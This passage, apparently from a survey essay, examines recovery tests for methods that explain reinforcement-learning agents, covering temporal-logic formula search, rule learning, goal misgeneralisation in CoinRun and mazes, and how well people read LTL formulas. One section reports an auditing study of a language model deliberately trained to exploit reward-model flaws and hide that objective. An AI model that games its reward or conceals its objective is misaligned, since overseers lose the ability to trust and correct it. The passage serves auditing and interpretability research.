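| F(a) ∧ F(b) ∧ G(¬h) | F(a) ∧ G(¬h); F(b) ∧ G(¬h) | P>0.5[F(a)] ∧ P>0.99[F(b)] |

FG(a) means that the agent eventually reaches campsite a and stays there, and GF(a) means that it keeps coming back.

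None of the five results is the full correct task, because PriTL leaves out anything that both groups do. In the last test, for instance, every policy had been trained to avoid holes, so the formula doesn't mention them. A fairer standard is whether PriTL found the requirement that the weaker tasks lacked, and by that standard it did well except in the third test, where FG(a) and GF(a) tied. The weaker policies didn't satisfy either formula often enough to tell the two apart. If the second group had included policies that repeatedly leave the campsite and return, they would have broken the tie, because they satisfy GF(a) but not FG(a).

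A second experiment is closer to a recovery test. Roy and colleagues trained policies on a single task and compared those that succeeded at least 95% of the time with half-trained ones that succeeded 50–90% of the time. They varied the number of policies from 10 to 60.

| Planted task | What PriTL found (probabilities omitted) |
|---|---|
| GF(a) ∨ GF(b) | GF(a) ∨ GF(b) at every sample size |
| GF(a) ∧ F(b) | F(b) with up to 40 policies; both parts with 50 or 60 |
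| F(a ∧ F(b)), "a and then b" | F(b) with 10 policies; F(a) and F(b) with more, but not their order |
| ¬h U a, "no hole before a" | G(¬h) at every sample size |

Roy and colleagues describe these as the expected formulas, but a strict recovery test would count only the first as a success at every sample size. The comparison group may explain why the order is missing in the third task. If half-trained policies usually fail by never reaching a campsite, and rarely by visiting the two in the wrong order, the order doesn't help separate the groups.

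PriTL can also return no formula, which the 2024 search can't do. Roy and colleagues used it to compare two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. It found a formula that separated the smaller versions but none for the larger ones. Because the search is exhaustive up to a set formula size, this result is evidence that no short formula separates the larger versions by the required margin. The Frozen Lake tests in the first table each took 2 to 24 seconds, excluding policy training. But PriTL needs an exact model with a finite number of states, which the parking task doesn't have.

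### Rules scored against the agent's own actions

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, trained agents on ordinary rewards, with no known specification to recover. They recorded the agents' states and actions and used a program to find short rules that reproduce the actions. Under one rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

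The main measure, the activation rate, is how often the rules give a particular action when the agent chose that action. For the two warehouse robots, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Without a planted answer, the 30% is hard to interpret, because the rule learner may have missed good rules, the predicates may have been inadequate, or the policy may not follow any short rules.

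The activation rate also doesn't penalize rules for being too broad. A rule that always predicts "move forward" would score 100% for moving forward, because the measure doesn't count the times when the agent does something else.

An experimenter could fairly easily turn this into a recovery test by writing a set of rules, training a network to imitate an agent that follows them, and running the rule learner on the network. The experimenter could then compare the learned rules with the original ones using two measures from Veronese and colleagues. Syntactic distance compares the conditions in two sets of rules, and semantic distance compares the actions that the rules give in the same situations. So far, Veronese and colleagues have used these measures to compare different agents and different stages of training.

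### How a query separates two formulas

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) tests whether a learner can recover known formulas, but without a trained agent. For each of 36 planted formulas, a simulated teacher uses the formula to label episodes as acceptable or not, and the learner has to identify the formula from the labels. The learner can choose which episodes to ask about.

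The learner starts with ten labelled episodes and keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with all of them. It then takes its current best guess and another remaining formula, and looks for an episode that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher labels that episode, and the learner removes every formula that disagrees with the label, including one of the two. If no such episode exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the second one without asking the teacher.

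To find the episode, the learner steps through both formulas together. After each step, it rewrites each formula to state what the rest of the episode must satisfy. It tries shorter episodes before longer ones and stops at the first episode that satisfies only one of the formulas.

The strict and loose formulas from the parking confusion matrix differ only in whether ∧ or ∨ joins ¬other car and ¬wall. If the car starts in the open and then passes 2.8 units from the other car with no wall nearby, the strict formula is false whatever happens next, but the loose one can still come true. If the next step puts the car in its spot, clear of everything, the episode satisfies the loose formula and violates the strict one, so a teacher who rejects the episode rules out the loose formula.

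The episode also has to be possible. A one-step episode with the car in its spot and close to the other car would separate the two formulas, but the simulator would never start there. Roy and Huang therefore restrict the search to feasible episodes when they have a model of the environment. They count two formulas as the same answer if no feasible episode separates them, which is the same-episodes standard described earlier. In their taxi task, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver" count as the same because delivery is impossible without a pickup.

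The tests covered 20 formulas on unrestricted episodes and 16 in simulated environments, with five runs each. When the learner compared its guess with every remaining candidate, it found the correct formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted episodes and 12.5 in the environments, including the ten initial labels. So few labels can be enough for a list of up to 5.1 million formulas because each one can rule out a large share of the list. Repeatedly halving a list of that size leaves one formula after about 22 labels, and many of the formulas were equivalent, so the learner did not need to distinguish between them.

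When the learner checked only three rivals before stopping, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs, depending on the order in which it considered the rivals. Roy and Huang then used random episodes to try to detect the wrong answers. On unrestricted episodes, 60 tests exposed all 44 failures. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. Comparing two parking formulas by running random cars will likely have the same problem, and searching for an episode that separates the formulas is much more reliable.

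A trained policy can't act as the teacher, because it chooses actions and doesn't label episodes. But a separating episode can still suggest a situation in which to test the policy. In the parking example, the experimenter could start the car just before the narrow gap and see whether it drives through or goes around. The policy's choice would be evidence for one formula over the other, although weaker than a label, since a good policy might avoid the gap for other reasons.

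### Hiding the answer from the investigators

In all of these tests, the program isn't given the planted answer, but the people who set it up know it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) hid the answer from the investigators as well. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

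The temporal-logic tests lack this kind of blinding, which could change their results. The 2024 search received the ground truth's own predicates and thresholds. Roy and Huang limited candidates to one more than the size of the planted formula, and they acknowledge that this assumes knowledge a user wouldn't have. Even an experimenter acting in good faith who knows the answer may stop searching once it appears, or keep adjusting the settings until it does.

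A blind version of the parking test would need two people. One writes the formula, keeps it secret and trains the car. The other receives the policy and the simulator, chooses the predicates, decides how many searches to run, and commits to one answer before seeing the formula. As with the confusion matrix, the test should use many cars, including some that no candidate formula fits. Marks and colleagues had four teams but only one model, so their result gives little evidence about how often the same teams would succeed with other objectives.

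The table below sorts the studies by what the method or team could access and by what the experimenters planted. None of the studies examined the internals of a network trained on a temporal-logic formula.

| Access | Formula | State machine | Other objective | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probabilities | Yuasa and colleagues' 2024 search; Roy and colleagues | Shehab and colleagues | – | Yuasa and colleagues' non-formal robot |
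| Episodes only, in some cases with the environment's dynamics | Kasenberg and Scheutz; Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | – | – | TLNet; Veronese and colleagues |
| Internal state | – | Koul and colleagues, Mode Counter | Marks and colleagues (three of four teams) | Koul and colleagues, Atari |
| Labels from a teacher, no agent | Roy and Huang | – | – | – |

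## What recovery shows about the quality of an explanation

Successful recovery is direct evidence only that an explanation conveys the agent's training objective. It is less informative for readers who want a description of what the agent does, an account of how its network works, or help with a practical task.

### The training objective

Once the experimenter has ruled out luck and shared construction, a match shows that the method can recover the training formula from a policy. Even then, the formula is only part of the objective, which also depended on distances, the scaling factor β and the discount factor. Together, these determine how much risk the car should take to park sooner.

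A method that always returned the training objective would rarely help developers, because they chose the reward themselves. They usually want to know what the agent learned from the reward, which can differ from the objective. The method would be more useful to an outsider, such as an auditor who receives a policy without its training records.

### Behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had worked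 just as well in training.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. A success rate alone can hide it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the success rate doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the coin.

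Leaving out the obstacles, the training objective is F(coin), but F(right end) fits the agent's behaviour better. A method that returned F(coin) would therefore pass the recovery test while misdescribing the agent, and one that returned F(right end) would fail even though its description was correct.

A recovery test can rank two methods in the wrong order. In an invented example, an experimenter trains 20 agents on F(coin), and five of them learn to go right instead. Method A always returns the training formula, and method B always describes what the agent does. The test gives A 20 out of 20 and B only 15, even though B is correct about every agent and A is wrong about five.

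| | Matches the training formula | Describes the agent correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Method B | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The formula search would probably resemble method A here. To evaluate F(coin), it trains a new agent on that formula in the same environment, where the coin is always at the right end. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across several random seeds, so the new agent would probably learn to go right too. It would then match the target closely, even in states where the coin is elsewhere. An agent trained on F(right end) should match about as well, so the search might return either formula.

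Training the candidates in more varied levels could fix this. If the coin's position varied, an agent trained on F(coin) would have to look for the coin, and its actions would no longer match those of a target that runs past the coin. A little variation may be enough, since Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalised far better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. However, the experimenter has to suspect that the coin's position matters before deciding to vary it.

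### Planted answers and how to check them

As CoinRun illustrates, a network might not use the answer that the experimenter planted. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this general objection to recovery tests in 2021. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that training a reinforcement-learning agent on an objective doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

The usual reply is that the experimenter can check the target's behaviour before running the explanation method. In CoinRun, the experimenter can move the coin and keep only the agents that go after it. Varying the training levels can also make such agents more common. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

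This is a good reply, but the experimenter has to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Moving the line would have revealed no problem, because its position already varied in training. They then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases (excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem), so it had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

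A little variation in training isn't always enough either. In another maze, the agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The experimenter should therefore test the trained agent separately, even if its training was varied. A sensible first step is to find predicates that are always true together in training and build situations where only one is true.

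A target that fails the check may have learned a different goal or no clear goal at all. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish these cases. For an observed episode τ, they calculate two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the episode if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
- p_dev(τ) is its probability if the policy is an arbitrary set of action rules, averaged over the possible policies.

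If the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt is usually the larger of the two probabilities, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal competently. The test used a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The numbers are the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a more probable episode.

| Policy | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is pursuing a goal |
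|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorised one route and gets lost elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes the two explanations were equally likely beforehand. The same calculation can estimate the agent's goal by comparing how probable the episode is under each possible goal. Langosco and colleagues note that one could obtain these probabilities by training an agent on each possible reward and recording its episodes, but that this is intractable in practice. The formula search does something similar for a short list of formulas, but compares action probabilities instead of episodes.

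This distinction changes the correct answer in a recovery test. If the target goes right, the correct answer is F(right end) or something close to it. If the target gets lost, the method should report that no formula fits.

The experimenter could rewrite the answer key to match what each target agent learned, but the key would then depend on an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed another experiment to distinguish the two.

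It is probably better to score the targets in two groups. Targets that pass the behaviour check give a fair recovery rate. The experimenter should also keep the targets that fail, because they show whether the method can detect a wrong goal. A method that recovers every formula in the first group but returns the training formula for every target in the second would be poor at finding faults.

### The network's internal computation

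The experiment on the CoinRun agent's goal also showed that the agent's behaviour reveals little about the rest of the network. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state.

They first looked at the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor passed through the wall all 114 times that it got there.

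The experimenters rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but its critic assigned a high value to being at the wall, and its actor moved right. No single formula describes all three. The formula search compares only action probabilities, so at best it can describe the actor. The same limit applies to Yuasa and colleagues' capture-the-flag and navigation policies, because they trained those with PPO as well.

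Even for the actor, the same behaviour can come from different computations. One parking network might calculate the car's distance from the nearest wall and steer away when it is small, while another might have memorised a steering angle for each part of the car park. If both networks give the same action probabilities, they have the same divergence from every candidate, so the search returns the same formula for both. Finding G(¬wall) therefore doesn't show that either network represents walls, or anything like the operator "always".

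If someone moved a wall, the network that calculates distances might adapt, while the one that memorised angles would probably drive into it. Recovering the formula in the original car park doesn't show which would happen.

An explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense if it reflects the model's real reasoning, and showing this requires evidence from inside the network. For instance, a researcher could look for activations that track the distance to the wall, change them, and see whether the car swerves as if the wall were closer. Koul and colleagues come closer to this kind of evidence by extracting state machines from the network's memory, but merging states that behave alike removes some internal detail from these machines too.

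### Usefulness to a person

A correct formula is only useful if people can understand it. Yuasa and colleagues did not test their formulas on people, and they list interpreting the formulas as a limitation of the method. Papers in this field commonly omit such tests. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

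In their own experiment, 62 people averaged 45% accuracy on a demanding task. Each person saw 30 capture-the-flag positions, each with a specification for the blue team, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan met it. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

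Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, or as decision trees. People tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Yuasa and colleagues suggest translating their formulas into natural language, but this result is a reason to doubt that translation alone would make the formulas much more useful.

People more familiar with formal methods answered somewhat more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 people who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

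The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. The parking formula has nine, not counting brackets, so it may be easier to read, although complexity had no significant effect within the range tested. The task was also harder than reading an explanation usually is, because people had to consider every plan a specification allowed, while someone reading an explanation may only need to know what the formula means.

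Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested this simpler skill in *Little Tricky Logic*. They asked people to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL, mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
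| Researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students in a logic course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These results are more favorable to formal explanations, since people translated most of the formulas correctly. Many of the mistakes also involved "until" and "next", which the formula search doesn't use. For example, some people thought that "red until green" could be true even if the green light never came on.

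People can still misread the formulas in the search. Some misjudged how much of a formula the operator F ("eventually") applied to, which matters for the capture-the-flag task clause, F(blue at flag ∧ ¬red at flag). This clause only requires the red agent to be away from the blue flag at the moment when the blue agent reaches the red one. Yuasa and colleagues paraphrase it as the blue agent eventually getting to the red flag and the red agent not getting to the blue one, which a reader could easily take to mean that the red agent never reaches the blue flag.

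The higher error rates for writing formulas are a problem for the experimenter, who has to write the ground truth. If the formula doesn't express what the experimenter meant, a recovery test won't reveal the mistake, because the agent trains on the formula as written and the method can still recover it perfectly.

In a 2024 follow-up, with Isabelle Hurley as first author, Siu and colleagues tested whether active learning, in which people work with the material instead of just reading it, helps them check specifications. One group used active learning, another also received feedback, and a third had neither. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The average was higher than in the 2023 study, but active learning doesn't seem to explain the increase.

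Another approach is to hide the formulas from the user. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that shows people video clips of an agent. The user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1" and "ends in lane 4". The system turns them into a temporal-logic formula and finds clips that satisfy it. The menus for a highway-driving agent allow 30,000 different queries.

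Amitai and colleagues chose menus after pilot studies in which people wrote their own questions. Many of the questions were too vague for a program to use, such as "The Frog can jump longer", about an agent playing Frogger. In one user study, people without technical training could understand and write queries with the menus. In another, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in an agent with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary of its behaviour.

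This is encouraging evidence for using temporal logic to search an agent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for using formulas as explanations, because the users learned about the agent from the clips. However, a recovered formula could be presented with clips that satisfy it and clips that narrowly violate it. Siu and colleagues also recommend pairing specifications with examples, and they suggest asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one.

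An experimenter could test directly whether recovery makes an explanation more useful. One group would receive the ground-truth formula, another the runner-up from the search, and a third no formula. All three would then predict what the car does in situations they haven't seen, such as a narrow gap between the other car and a wall. If people with the correct formula did no better than people with none, a higher recovery rate would probably not help people make such predictions.

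### From the test to an unknown agent

A high recovery rate applies to agents like those tested, but the agents people most want to explain may be quite different. Yuasa and colleagues gave their search the right predicates and a short list of candidates. They also assumed that the target is near-optimal and stationary, meaning its action probabilities in a given state don't change over time.

Each difference can lower the success rate. Suppose a method recovers 80% of formulas in the test. In practice, the user lists suitable predicates half of the time, 60% of agents have an aim that fits the template, and 80% are close enough to optimal. If the method needs all three conditions and they are independent, its success rate falls to 19%:

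0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.19

These invented numbers illustrate how quickly several moderate problems add up. The search would still return a formula for the other 81% of agents.

The predicates are a particular concern for agents with the wrong goal. The method would be least able to find the true goal in these cases, when the developer most needed to know it. For example, a developer who wanted an agent to collect coins would naturally list "coin" and "enemy", but might not think of "right end" because they never intended the agent to go there for its own sake. No candidate could then describe what the agent had learned.

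Requiring a near-optimal target doesn't solve this problem. The CoinRun agent performed well in its training levels, so it would probably have met the requirement there, and its fault appeared only when the coin was moved.

The experimenter can measure some of these effects before using the method on an unknown agent. The blind test described earlier would show how much the recovery rate depends on knowing the right predicates. The experimenter could also test targets at different stages of training and record how quickly the recovery rate falls as the targets get worse. These results would give users a better idea of when to trust the method than a single success rate for well-trained agents.

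### Why the test is still worth running

If a method can't find a formula when it has the right predicates, a short list of candidates and a target agent that demonstrably learned the formula, it is unlikely to do better on an unknown agent. These advantages also make success hard to generalise.

Suppose that half of all new methods are good. Good methods pass an easy recovery test 95% of the time, and bad ones pass 60% of the time through luck or shared construction. A pass raises the probability that a method is good from 50% to only 61%, but a failure lowers it to 11%. An easy test is therefore much better at ruling methods out than at confirming them. A pass would be stronger evidence on a harder test that bad methods rarely pass.

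Recovery tests also allow direct comparisons between methods. Two papers may report good results on different agents, with different predicates and measures of quality. In a shared recovery test, the experimenter can give every method the same targets, predicates and computing budget, and judge matches by the same standard.

Comparing the methods target by target can also reveal a difference between them with a small sample. Suppose two methods each try to explain 40 targets. On 25, both succeed or both fail. Of the other 15, only the first method succeeds on 12 and only the second on 3. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

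The comparison is fair only if the methods have similar access to the agent. A method given the action probabilities has an advantage over one given only recorded episodes, so the experimenter should report what each method received. The targets must also pass the behaviour check. Otherwise, as in the example with methods A and B, the test can give a method a higher score for missing what the agent learned.
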